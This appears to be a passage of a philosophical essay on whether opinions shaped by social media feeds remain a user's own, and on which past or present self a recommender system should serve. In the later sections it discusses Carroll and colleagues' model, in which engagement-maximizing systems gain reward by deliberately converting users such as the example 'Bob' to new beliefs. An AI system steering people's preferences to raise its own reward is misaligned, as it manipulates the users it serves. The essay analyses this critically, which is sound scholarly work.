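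Researchers can randomize which accounts people follow without a company's help. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers encouraged some of 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive-minded creators for four and a half months before the 2024 election. Paying people to follow certain accounts for five years would be expensive but possible. Outside researchers can't assign feeds to new accounts, though. Neil Malhotra, one of the academics who worked with Meta, says in Stanford Graduate School of Business' *A Surprising Discovery About Facebook's Role in Driving Polarization* that research on a company's internal data requires either the company's cooperation or new laws.

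Munger's more basic objection, in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, is that platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat an experiment on them. A five-year study would be out of date by the time it ended. Enrolling a new group of users every year would help, because researchers could then compare people who had used the platform for the same length of time but joined it at different times.

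By the time of its 2020 audit, Twitter had kept a random group of users on the chronological feed for four years, which is the hardest part of running a long-term experiment on how a feed changes people's views. But Twitter did not ask those users about their views as part of the audit.

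## When a changed view is still the user's own

Even a perfect five-year experiment could show only that a feed had changed people's views, not that anyone had wronged them. Parents, teachers, friends and newspapers change people's views all the time. If a view stopped being one's own whenever someone else influenced it, nobody would have views of their own. Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own judgements and desires. Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that a recommendation doesn't threaten autonomy merely by leading a person to something she would not otherwise have chosen.

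So the complaint has to be about something more specific, such as how the influence worked or whether the person could have resisted it. Philosophers have proposed several tests, which give different answers in a case like the following.

Helen used to think her country should admit more immigrants. Her feed suggested posts by an activist who wanted the country to admit fewer, and she wrote some angry replies. The replies led the software to suggest similar activists, and she followed four of them. Over a year she read their posts, argued with some, looked up a few of their figures and came to agree with the activists. She is glad she changed her mind and thinks she used to be naive. She knows software selects the posts she sees, but not how. The company wanted her to keep scrolling and did not care what she thought about immigration.

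The answer should be the same if Helen starts out against immigration and ends up in favour, because the tests concern how she came to hold her view and how she holds it now, not whether it is correct.

### Whether she endorses the view

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, to do or have something, from second-order desires (also known as meta-preferences), which are about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. If he takes the drug anyway, he is, in Frankfurt's words, a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". On this view, a desire is a person's own if she wants it to be the one that moves her.

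Helen easily passes Frankfurt's test, since she is glad of her new view and wants it to guide how she votes. But Frankfurt designed the test for desires, and an opinion on immigration also involves beliefs about wages, housing and crime. Wanting to hold a belief is a poor reason for holding it. If a man reluctantly concludes that the factory in his home town ought to close, the conclusion is still plainly his. Endorsing an opinion therefore has to mean thinking, on reflection, that one has good reasons for it, whether or not one likes the conclusion. Helen also passes this version of the test.

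But the feed may have shaped Helen's endorsement as well. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, objects that appealing to higher levels of desire can never guarantee autonomy, because those desires may themselves come from indoctrination or manipulation. Suppose that besides posting figures, Helen's activists told their followers that people who disagreed were naive and that it took courage to see the truth. Helen now calls her former self naive, using the activists' word. Asking whether she wants to be glad about her view doesn't help, because the same posts may have influenced that answer too.

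Frankfurt thought that once a person was wholeheartedly behind a desire, there was no need to ask further whether it was her own, and he accepted that it then did not matter how she had come to be that way. An ordinary upbringing shows why he might accept this. A woman whose parents taught her to be honest, and to value honesty, endorses their teaching by a standard they gave her. If that made her endorsement invalid, a good upbringing would be no better than a cult in this respect. Hyun's objection therefore works only if we can distinguish acceptable from unacceptable shaping, which requires looking at how the person acquired the view.

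### How she came to hold it

John Christman proposed such a test in 1991. He began from theories like Frankfurt's, according to Quante (2012), in *Assessing “non-alienation” in John Christman’s conception of personal autonomy*, and added the person's biography. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions. Applied to a view instead of a desire, they come to this:

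1. The person did not resist the development of the view when she attended to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

The first condition is hard to apply to Helen because she saw only part of the process. She knew she was reading, arguing and checking figures, and she did not resist, but she didn't know that the software kept suggesting activists because she was likely to argue with them. Had she known, she might not have minded, or she might have been annoyed enough to look for the other side. Whether she meets the condition depends on how she would have reacted, and even Helen can't be sure of that.

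Many users could not tell whether the feed had influenced their views. In the experiment on X, the comparison group suggests that about four in five of the people who held anti-Zelensky views after switching the algorithm on would have held them anyway. This estimate assumes that the algorithm moved nobody away from those views. The rest held them because of the feed, but none of these people can find out which group they belong to.

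A year of arguing and looking things up gives a user plenty of time for reflection, as the second condition requires. Someone who absorbed the same posts while half asleep might not meet that condition.

Mele points out that Christman's conditions concern only a person's reflection on how a desire developed, and reports that Christman told him he also wanted to require minimal rationality in the present. The added requirement matters for feeds because Helen could form her view carefully and then mute everyone who disagreed with her. She would still meet the original conditions, though she might now hold the view only because nothing challenges it.

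Mele later used an example of two colleagues to show why the history of a person's values matters. Ann loves philosophy and works at it twelve hours a day. Beth is equally talented but, after years of careful thought, values other things more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now endorses her working life as wholeheartedly as Ann does, so Frankfurt's test gives the same result for both, yet most people think only Ann's values are her own.

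Mele's explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mind and left her with values she can't shed. This test is more lenient than Christman's because it rules out certain bad histories without requiring that the person would have approved of every step. Nobody bypassed Helen's judgement, since the activists' posts had to overcome her objections.

However, Mele also thinks autonomous people need beliefs that let them deliberate in an informed way, and this is the condition Helen is most likely to fail. X's algorithm showed people far fewer posts from news organizations and more from activists. If her feed showed every crime by an immigrant and never the overall crime rate, she may have reasoned well from a badly skewed sample.

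### What else she can hear and say

Frankfurt, Christman and Mele all examine the person's mind or its past. Philosophers such as Catriona Mackenzie, Natalie Stoljar and Marina Oshana have developed relational accounts, on which autonomy also depends on social conditions. A mild version holds that people need education and others to argue with if they are to learn to reflect. In Oshana's stronger version, autonomy partly consists in having real options and not being under someone else's control. A slave therefore lacks autonomy, however much he endorses his life. But Gerald Dworkin, whose account resembled Frankfurt's, accepted that a person could autonomously choose to live as a slave.

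On a relational account, whether Helen's view is her own also depends on her surroundings, including whether she has colleagues who disagree with her and will discuss it, and whether she has the time and money to read anything else. If the activists' followers have become her main friends and would turn on her for changing her mind again, she is less free in holding her view than someone who thinks the same but would lose nothing by giving it up.

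Baumann (2008) argues that a theory of autonomy should fit the facts of our social lives, and should also describe something valuable that can serve its purpose in politics, law and personal life. Relational accounts meet the first requirement well but have trouble with the second. They are better suited to judging whole lives than single opinions, and they risk implying that the political views of people with few options are not really their own, which would be insulting and could become an excuse for ignoring their votes. The advantage of relational accounts is that they identify things other people can change, such as whether Helen could leave the platform without losing her friends.

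### Whether anyone manipulated her

Helen might also ask whether somebody did this to her. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Persuasion and coercion are usually open, since one offers reasons and the other takes away options. Susser and colleagues think a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulating its customers, though perhaps justifiably, while one that prints nutrition labels is not.

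By this definition, probably nobody manipulated Helen into her view on immigration. The activists argued openly. The company hid how it chose her posts, and it may have manipulated her into spending more time on the app. That was its goal, and her new opinion was a by-product. The definition doesn't clearly cover an opinion that someone acquires through manipulation aimed at something else.

Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, deny that manipulation has to be hidden. They count it as manipulation to undermine someone's power to decide, for example by preying on emotions, passing whims or mental shortcuts, in order to change what that person does. Casinos without clocks do this by concealment, but many human weaknesses sway us just as much when we know about them. Even if Helen saw a notice every morning that her feed had been filled with the posts most likely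 to make her angry, she might still get angry.

Susser and colleagues would reply that people can allow for an influence once they know about it, and that apparently open manipulation is mostly a failed attempt at hidden manipulation. Research could settle part of this dispute by measuring how much that knowledge helps people. The answer matters to anyone who regulates feeds. If the wrong lies in hiding the influence, a platform can correct it by disclosing how it ranks posts, but if Benn and Lazar are right, disclosure may do nothing to solve the problem.

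Klenk offers a third account, in which manipulation is careless influence. Roughly, a manipulator doesn't care whether the influence works by showing people good reasons. This account fits engagement ranking better than the hidden-influence account does, because X's formula scores a post higher for a predicted reply whether or not the post makes sense. But it may also count too many other things as manipulation, including a good deal of ordinary advertising.

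Even if someone did manipulate Helen, her view could still be her own. Klenk and Hancock argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated while remaining fully autonomous, so the claim that manipulative technology reduces autonomy needs evidence. For example, a woman might use guilt to get her brother to a clinic when he has wanted to stop smoking for years. She manipulates him into acting on a wish he already had.

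A company can also wrong a user without making her opinion any less her own. Bonicalzi and colleagues separate the abilities that make someone autonomous from the right to be treated as autonomous. An experienced user who sees through a misleading headline keeps her abilities intact, but the website still failed to treat her as autonomous when it tried to mislead her. Helen could therefore have a grievance against the company but no reason to disown her opinion.

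Benn and Lazar think manipulation is worse when it is more likely to succeed and when it leaves the person with a much worse choice. Since most attempts to influence people online have little chance of changing any one person, they conclude that most people have only a weak complaint. They accept that an unlikely attempt, if it succeeds, affects the victim's autonomy as much as one that was certain to succeed, but they think it shows less disrespect. They make an exception for people whose whole view of the world has shifted significantly because of targeted advertisements and recommendations, which they call a morally serious kind of manipulation. Helen changed her mind on one issue, so the exception probably doesn't cover her.

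Benn and Lazar are more troubled by what they call stochastic manipulation, in which a small chance of moving each person adds up to a significant effect on a group. A shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election. They object to the power this gives a few people over everyone else, which even a careful examination of Helen's mind would not reveal. They suggest it may be even worse that feeds steer people towards human manipulators who lie to them and play on their fears. If Helen's activists had manipulated her in this way, she could have a serious complaint against them, and indirectly against the system that led her to them.

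### Whether she could have changed course

Nora Ammann, who works on AI safety, asks in *The Value Change Problem (sequence)* when a change in someone's values is legitimate. She borrows the term "legitimate" from political philosophy, where it often describes how a government came to power rather than whether its policies are good. She judges legitimacy by how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

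Ammann compares three people who come to love jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something, so he listens to jazz attentively for weeks. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love jazz. Finley has no opinion about jazz until a recommender system keeps showing videos about it. Ammann considers Daniel's change legitimate, Elsa's illegitimate, and Finley's somewhere in between. Finley does not set out to explore anything, and the company selects videos more for profit than to broaden Finley's tastes. Like the cult, such platforms can also exploit psychological weaknesses and make it harder to change course, but Ammann thinks the cult is far more coercive.

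Helen's case is closest to Finley's, though she did more of the work herself. She never planned to reconsider immigration, but that seems a weak objection, because people seldom plan to change their minds. Her ability to change course is more important. She could unfollow the activists at any time, but this may achieve less than she expects. On TikTok, topics that test accounts had rejected came back once the accounts stopped signalling disinterest. On X, switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. She would also need a reason to suspect that something needed correcting.

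Ammann is harsher in a later essay, *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*. She argues that recommender systems steer users illegitimately because users take no meaningful part in the change and the ordering of posts reduces their ability to correct it. A comment on the essay objects that most of these systems optimize only one step ahead, so any change in users is a side effect. The commenter adds that even a benevolent company would not know how to specify which changes are legitimate. Ammann agrees with most of this and says some of the pressure on users comes from the economic setting in which companies use the software.

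The objection is a good reason not to accuse the software of having a plan, but it makes little difference to Helen. Reversing the change in her views would be just as easy or hard for her whether or not anyone had planned it.

Ammann acknowledges that the test would forbid some good changes, such as making everyone in the world peaceful at the press of a button, unless people could back out. She accepts this because she thinks abandoning the test would risk much worse. She also says that AI systems should not prevent legitimate changes, so it would also have been wrong for Helen's feed to hide every post that might have unsettled her old opinion.

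### Frustrated wishes and self-discovery

Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommender systems make it harder for people to be themselves in one respect and easier in another. He divides authenticity into two parts, acting on the desires one wants to have, which he takes from Frankfurt, and understanding oneself.

He thinks feeds frustrate the first by design, because they rely on behaviour that is weak evidence of second-order desires. Someone who stops at a video for twelve seconds may think it a waste of time, or may have looked away because his wife was talking to him.

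As evidence of the frustration, Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which 78% of participants set limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. The experiment cut screen time by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. This is good evidence that many people spend longer on their phones than they want to, but not that feeds leave them with opinions they would rather not have. A feed could keep Helen scrolling longer than she wants every evening for a year and still give her an opinion she endorses. Brown also overstates the limits of current systems in saying that they cannot track second-order desires. Tapping "not interested" comes close to expressing one, and X gives it a large weight.

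Brown is more hopeful about self-understanding. He describes Ellie House, a BBC journalist who kept getting recommendations for series with lesbian storylines, and then a playlist labelled "sapphic", and came to realize that she was bisexual. The philosopher Casey Doyle has warned that people who let an algorithm tell them what is in their minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that the recommendations led House to ask a question about herself, but she worked out the answer on her own.

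But people can misread why they are shown something. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim whose feed fills with posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative Muslim woman, and starts avoiding her conservative relatives. The software actually chose the posts because of her neighbourhood. Brown therefore wants platforms to explain their recommendations, especially how "users like you" are alike.

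Helen could similarly mistake the activists' presence in her feed for a sign that she had doubted her old opinion all along, when the software had suggested them because she was likely to argue with them. An explanation of why they appeared would remove one bad reason for keeping her new view, but she would still have to decide whether to keep it.

Bonicalzi and colleagues also see benefits and dangers. By removing irrelevant options, recommendations can help people act on their own interests and think properly about the options that remain. A feed that filtered out unreliable sources could support autonomy, because people with little time often reason best by relying on experts. But feeds can also spread falsehoods, and can show similar people such uniform content that they seldom meet a challenge to their views. The researchers ask designers to weigh these benefits and dangers but don't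 say how. They are most concerned about systems that exploit common mental weaknesses to steer people, especially the young, towards what serves someone else's interests.

### Whether feeds differ in kind from older media

None of these dangers is entirely new, so critics of feeds need to say how feeds differ from newspapers and television. The best answer is that feeds combine personal tailoring, constant feedback and opacity. An editor chooses one front page for all readers, whereas Helen's feed is hers alone and changes with everything she does on it. Susser and colleagues contrast older advertisements, which people saw as they drove past, with platforms that adjust to each person during use.

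A newspaper may be just as biased as Helen's feed, but anyone can buy a copy, so rivals and neighbours can point out what it printed and what it left out. Nobody else sees Helen's feed. A friend also adapts to her reactions, but she knows him, can ask why he brought something up, and need not worry that he is doing the same to millions of others. The recommender system adapts to her as a friend does and reaches as many people as a newspaper, but it is harder to question than either.

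One can argue that recommender systems don't differ in kind from older forms of influence, because each of their elements has a precedent. Door-to-door canvassers adjusted their pitch to the householder, television producers followed the ratings, and readers never saw the stories that editors rejected. Benn and Lazar themselves say that advertisers have always exploited mental shortcuts, and that being addictive doesn't make a feed much more manipulative than a video game.

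Tailoring is also less powerful than its sellers claim. White (2024), in *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, cites a 2009 study in which about 8% of users accounted for 85% of clicks on advertisements, and a 2013 study of more than a million customers that found online advertisements had little or no effect on people aged 20 to 40. White also rejects the idea that apps seize attention automatically, because past experience and motivation affect what people notice. Evidence about advertisements applies only partly to posts that people came to read. But Fox News also had a larger estimated effect on American votes than Twitter did. Parents, too, influence their children for years before the children can reflect on it, and the children cannot opt out.

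These points show that feeds may be weaker than older influences, but not whether they differ in kind. The combination does seem to be new, and its most important feature is that users have no common record of what a feed has shown them. When a newspaper misleads its readers, others can warn them, but Helen's friends don't know what to warn her about. This is a good reason to want explanations and outside audits, but a much weaker reason to doubt that her opinion is her own. If she had got it from talk radio, she would have seen no more of how the material was selected.

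### Where the tests disagree

Two variations on Helen's story show how much the tests differ. In the first, the platform's owner secretly boosts the activists and plays on Helen's anger to turn users against immigration. In the second, the company is as indifferent as in the original, but Helen wishes she had never reached her conclusion because she lost a friend over it.

| Test | Original case | Secret political boost | Unwelcome conclusion |
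|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | Her own | Her own | Not her own, if endorsing a view means wanting to have it |
| Christman's history test | Her own, unless seeing the selection would have made her resist | Probably not her own, because she would have resisted had she known | Her own, if she did not resist at the time |
| Hidden influence | No manipulation over immigration | Manipulation | No manipulation over immigration |
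| Ability to change course | Partly legitimate | Less legitimate, though she can still unfollow | Partly legitimate |

On a relational account, Helen's changed view may or may not be her own in each of the three cases, depending on whom else she can talk to and what she would lose by changing her mind again.

The tests disagree partly because they concern different things. In *AI-powered recommender systems and the preservation of personal autonomy*, del Valle and Lara (2023) divide autonomy into competence and authenticity, and someone can reason competently towards a view she feels no attachment to. Manipulation is a separate issue because it concerns what somebody else did to her. The secret boost would give Helen a strong complaint against the owner. But if she checked the activists' arguments and they were sound, she would not need to give up the conclusion, just as a juror need not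 ignore good evidence because a paid lawyer presented it.

The most useful test for an opinion may be whether the person holding it responds to reasons. Bonicalzi and colleagues take this criterion for autonomy from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Suppose a careful study showed that one of the activists' central statistics was wrong. If Helen would reconsider, her view is her own in the sense that matters most for an opinion, even though a feed led her to it. If she would dismiss the study because the activists had taught her to distrust all such studies, then her gladness and the care she took at the start count for little. Many people who got their politics from their parents would fail this test. Helen can try it today without knowing how the software chose her posts.

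## Which self a feed should serve when preferences change

Suppose Helen does respond to reasons, so her new view on immigration is her own. The company that runs her feed still has to decide which posts to show her. A year ago she might have asked to see nothing from anti-immigration activists, and today she would ask for more of them. Companies defend their feeds by saying that they give people what they want. If the feed helped to change what Helen wants, the company also needs to say whether it means what she wanted a year ago or what she wants now.

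### Past, present and future wishes

The philosopher Derek Parfit discussed a similar problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a man's strongest wish in his youth was to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later, and now that he is older he has no interest in poetry. Few people think he has a reason to write poems for the sake of his younger self. Yet most people think a man of thirty should save for what he will want at seventy, and it is hard to explain why wishes he doesn't have yet should count if wishes he no longer has do not.

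One response is the present-aim theory, which holds that what people have reason to do depends on what they want now. One objection is that a thirty-year-old who cares nothing about old age would have no reason to save. Parfit's preferred version of the theory can avoid this by treating some aims as irrational, however sincerely someone holds them. Feeds raise another difficulty because they can change what a person wants. Once the feed has turned Helen against immigration, her present wishes are the new ones, so a feed that followed this theory would never have a reason to undo the change.

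L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), doubts that people can always compare the lives open to them. Someone who has never had a child can't know what it will be like, and having one may also change what they care about. Paul also imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Existing vampires all love it, but that may only be because becoming a vampire changed what they like. Paul concludes that nobody can make such a choice by estimating how good the experience will be, though they can still choose it to find out who they would become.

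The usual objection is that people can use probabilities, as they do in other uncertain decisions. Someone unsure about parenthood can ask many parents and estimate the chances of loving or hating it. This works better for feeds than for vampires, since feeds seldom change anyone so drastically and a platform has records of many users who went through similar changes. But those records have the same flaw as the vampires' testimony. Even if nearly everyone who ends up with Helen's new opinion is glad to have it, that is weak evidence that a feed should have led her there.

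Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that people take all their selves into account. In Cardiff University's *Choosing for Changing Selves*, he describes the present self as making decisions for a collective of past, present and future selves until the next one takes over. When he considers becoming a parent, he should count the values he would have as a parent, though he may give his present values somewhat more weight. He may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices for him. In symbols,

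value of an outcome = Σ wᵢ × uᵢ

where uᵢ is how much self i values the outcome and wᵢ is that self's weight. The weights add up to one. If the outcome is uncertain, the person also multiplies by its probability, as they judge it now.

In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory includes too little about how much weight to give different selves. She discusses his example of Fernando, who can join a pension scheme that will give a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to join, but the decision is irreversible, and he knows that when he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should join, partly because people may reasonably give more weight to selves that resemble their present one.

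Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now but will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, even though her later values seem better. Pettigrew's theory could allow Fernanda to give her later self more weight for that reason, but it doesn't require her to. It offers a way to combine the selves' preferences once someone has decided how much each self should count.

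### A model in which the person can change

In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues put the problem into mathematical form. They started from the usual model of reinforcement learning, in which the world is in a state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and the system gets a reward R(s, a, s′). The usual model has one reward function, which never changes. Theirs adds the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they would score an action, such as their preferences, beliefs and mood. The reward becomes

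Rθ(s, a, s′)

which is the score the person gives when in state θ. The system's actions can change θ as well as s.

In this notation, a person in one state can score what happens to them in another. A sober woman can score a friend handing her the car keys when she is drunk, and she may score it differently once she is drunk. Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best by the scores of every state the person could be in.

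The main example is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories or leave them out. Seeing them once makes him a believer, and he goes back to his old self if the feed stops showing them.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Leave them out |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's score at first | −100 | +10 |
| Bob's score once converted | +100 | −100 |

Each Bob uses his scores to judge both of his possible lives. The original Bob wants the feed to leave out conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, while the converted Bob wants to see them even if he stops believing them.

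Suppose the system adds up the score that Bob gives at each moment:

total = Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Here θₜ is Bob's state at step t. Over H steps, leaving him alone gives a total reward of 10 × H. Converting him gives a reward of −100 at the first step and 100 at every later one, for a total of 100 × (H − 2).

| Steps counted | Leave Bob alone | Convert him |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
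| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that optimizes over more than two steps therefore converts him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems built to maximize total engagement over time use roughly this sum, because each click reflects the user's tastes at the time.

A stronger objection from Bob would only delay his conversion. Even if he scored the first showing at −1,000, a system that looked 13 steps ahead would convert him. The sum counts his objection once, although he objects to every later showing too. Carroll and colleagues prove this more generally for simple cases with two cognitive states and an irreversible change. If the person's average score after the change would be higher than the best average available without it, a system that looks far enough ahead will cause the change, however much the person dislikes it at first.

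### Whether the numbers settle it

A defender of this sum could accept the result and argue that, if the scores are right, the converted Bob gains more than the original Bob loses, so converting him makes his life better on the whole. Carroll and colleagues reply that this argument depends on two disputed assumptions. One is that a person's welfare is the sum of how well off they are at each moment. The other is that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 points from the other.

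Treating points as equal across moods can lead to absurd results. Suppose a woman in a calm mood scores being left alone at 5 and a nudge at 0, while in an excited mood she scores them at 25 and 20. A nudge makes her excited, and leaving her alone calms her down. In either mood, she would rather be left alone. If she starts calm, leaving her alone for three steps earns 15 points, but nudging her twice and then leaving her alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system nudges her, even though she never wants it to, because she scores both options higher when she is excited.

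Letting Bob's objection grow with the number of steps, so that it always outweighs the gain from converting him, may not fix the example. The converted Bob could raise his own scores in reply, and neither version of Bob would have a reason to stop.

The scores alone may not be enough to decide which self a feed should serve. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She is tired, and in that state she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has energy, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. These numbers are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but would not want the feed to convert Bob. If they are right about both, any rule based only on the scores must get one of the cases wrong.

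Pettigrew's weights could distinguish the two cases, but someone would have to choose the weights. With equal weights, showing Bob conspiracy theories scores 0 on average and leaving them out scores −45, so the feed should show them. It should leave them out only if the converted Bob's weight is below about 35%. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a person who reconsidered the weights at every decision could end up with inconsistent plans. This is a particular problem if selves that more closely resemble the present self get more weight, because converting Bob would then give the converted Bob's values more weight.

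### Eight rules for choosing whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues test eight objectives a system might pursue on Bob and on Derek, a reluctant poet adapted from Parfit's example. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he does nothing to pursue it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but he would then find that he disliked being a poet.

The table gives the best policy under each objective for Derek, and for an unconverted Bob when the system looks at least three steps ahead.

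| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person at the end | Convert him | Push him into poetry |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have been at each moment without the system | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
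| Constrained | The person at each moment, but the system must not alter how their preferences develop | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged | Whichever self the designer picks | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| Unambiguously desirable | Every possible self, each with a veto | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

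The real-time objective adds up the scores a person gives at each step, and maximizing that total means converting Bob. The objective does better with Derek, because his unhappiness as a poet would lower the total at every step. It gives bad results when a person objects to a change that would lead them to give higher scores.

The final objective lets the person judge everything at the end. This is appealing because people often understand their lives better in hindsight. A company does something similar if it judges a feed by asking users after a year whether they are glad they joined. But a system can get a better rating by changing the person who gives it. Under this objective, the feed would convert Bob even if it planned only one step ahead, because the converted Bob would give 100 points to being shown the content, while the original Bob would give only 10 to not being shown it.

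### Keeping faith with the initial self

The initial objective seems to solve this problem because it counts only the original Bob's scores, so a system gains nothing by making him easier to please. This works if Bob dislikes conspiracy theories when the system first learns his tastes.

If a user already believes certain claims, the system keeps showing them to him indefinitely. If he begins to doubt them for his own reasons, the system's best policy is to win him back, because it still scores content the way he did as a believer. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". Periodically relearning his preferences might not free him, because the system would have kept him a believer until then, and he would ask for more of the same.

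They describe how a system could lock someone into her current tastes by keeping new experiences away from her. In the video game Overcooked, a person and a robot cook together. Suppose the player at first enjoys only delivering finished dishes, but would come to enjoy handling onions if she tried it. A robot that serves her initial tastes has an incentive to block her way to the onions, even when letting her through would raise the score. A feed could do the same less visibly by never playing folk music to a jazz fan.

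Sometimes people want a system to hold them to an earlier decision. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and help her order fast food. If the assistant refuses, it overrides an adult's current request. If it complies, her earlier request was useless. The right answer probably depends on whether she has reconsidered or is only hungry at the moment. The initial objective can't account for this because it ignores everything she wants later.

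Derek's case shows that serving the initial self can also push someone away from who he was. By his initial scores, the best thing the assistant can do is get him to write poetry and keep him at it. He then becomes a man who dislikes being a poet and scores his new life at −10 at every step, while the assistant goes on encouraging him for the sake of an ambition he no longer has. The policy would be the same however low his later scores were. So a system that ignores changes in people's preferences can still cause them, because pursuing what a person wants most may change him.

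### Allowing for change, or forbidding it

The natural-shift objective is meant to avoid lock-in by using the preferences the person would have had at each moment without the system. Carroll and colleagues' 2022 proposal to penalize feeds for shifting tastes used a version of this idea. If Bob would have lost interest in conspiracy theories anyway, the feed may adapt to that change. But, like the 2022 proposal, the objective doesn't reward improvements that only the system could have brought about. It also fails Derek. He would have kept his ambition without encouragement, so the assistant serves that ambition by encouraging him.

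The constrained objective forbids all influence on preferences and, within that limit, has the system serve the person as they are at each moment. It handles Bob and Derek well because it leaves both of them alone, and in most of the paper's examples it permits only doing nothing. A feed may be unable to follow this rule, since any selection of posts influences the reader to some extent.

The myopic objective counts only the reward from the next step, so it gives the system no incentive to convert Bob for the sake of later rewards. It still leads the system to recommend clickbait and, if Bob is already converted, to keep him that way.

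A system can also favor long-term results more than its design suggests. In 2016 YouTube chose each video partly by how long it expected the whole viewing session to last, which depends on what the viewer watches afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations, under idealized conditions it ends up with the policy a long-term planner would choose. A company could therefore say truthfully that its system picks one video at a time, even if the system plans ahead in effect.

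### Picking the right self, or asking all of them

Under the privileged objective, the designer decides which self is right. That self might be an ideal Bob, who knows all the facts and thinks clearly. If the designer chooses well, the results for Bob are fine. But nobody can consult an ideal Bob, and inferring his wishes from the real Bob's behaviour would require an accurate account of all the ways people misjudge what they want. In practice, the designer would decide what Bob ought to want. Even a good choice can have odd results, since the assistant turns Derek into someone else if the designer sides with his ambitious self.

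Carroll and colleagues' own proposal gives every self a veto. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(πₙₒₒₚ) for every θ

Here EUθ(π) is the total score that the person in state θ would expect to give the policy, and πₙₒₒₚ is the policy of doing nothing. The condition means that every self the person could become must consider the system at least as good as having none. Among the policies that meet it, the system picks one that it could not make better for one self without making it worse for another.

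This test allows some influence. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Pettigrew has suggested a similar test for nudges, which requires that people judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it.

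In Bob's and Derek's cases, the veto works by making the system do nothing, but it also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana. The more kinds of person someone could become, the more vetoes there are, and a feed could lead Helen in many directions. It is also unclear what doing nothing would mean for a feed. A chronological feed is the obvious candidate, but Helen's would already include posts from activists the software suggested.

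These examples are tiny, and Carroll and colleagues designed them to show that each objective can fail. They don't show how often it would fail on a real platform, or whether one of the eight would do well enough in most cases. But the objectives fail even though the examples assume that the system knows exactly how every self would score every action. Real systems would have to infer these scores from clicks and survey answers, and better data alone would not remove the problem.

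The model also cannot directly represent what people think about being changed. It can represent the original Bob's dislike of conspiracy theories, but not that he would accept a change of mind after a fair argument and resent one caused by a rigged feed. That distinction is central to Ammann's test of whether someone could direct or stop a change.

### Whether satisfying preferences is a good enough reason

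All eight objectives are based on the assumption that a system should satisfy someone's preferences, but they differ on whose. Khosrowi and Beck (2026) question this assumption in *Like It or Not*. They say that the usual account of recommender systems, in which software estimates what users prefer and recommends items that fit, depends on the idea that satisfying preferences makes people better off. They call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective" because the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related.

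Ranking by engagement treats what people do as a sign of what they want. Tech Policy Press' *It's Time to Rethink the Assumptions That Guide the Design of Tech* describes a second step, treating what people want as what is best for them. Khosrowi and Beck's criticism applies to both steps. The practice they criticise is common. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) points out that researchers still mostly judge recommender systems by measures that treat behaviour as the truth about satisfaction.

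Changing preferences make the second step harder to defend. In an example from Parfit, someone offers to inject you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure but makes you wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. He promises you a lifetime's supply. If satisfying desires were good in itself, and more of it were always better, he would be doing you a great favour. Creating a craving in someone and then satisfying it is no more of a favour when a feed does it.

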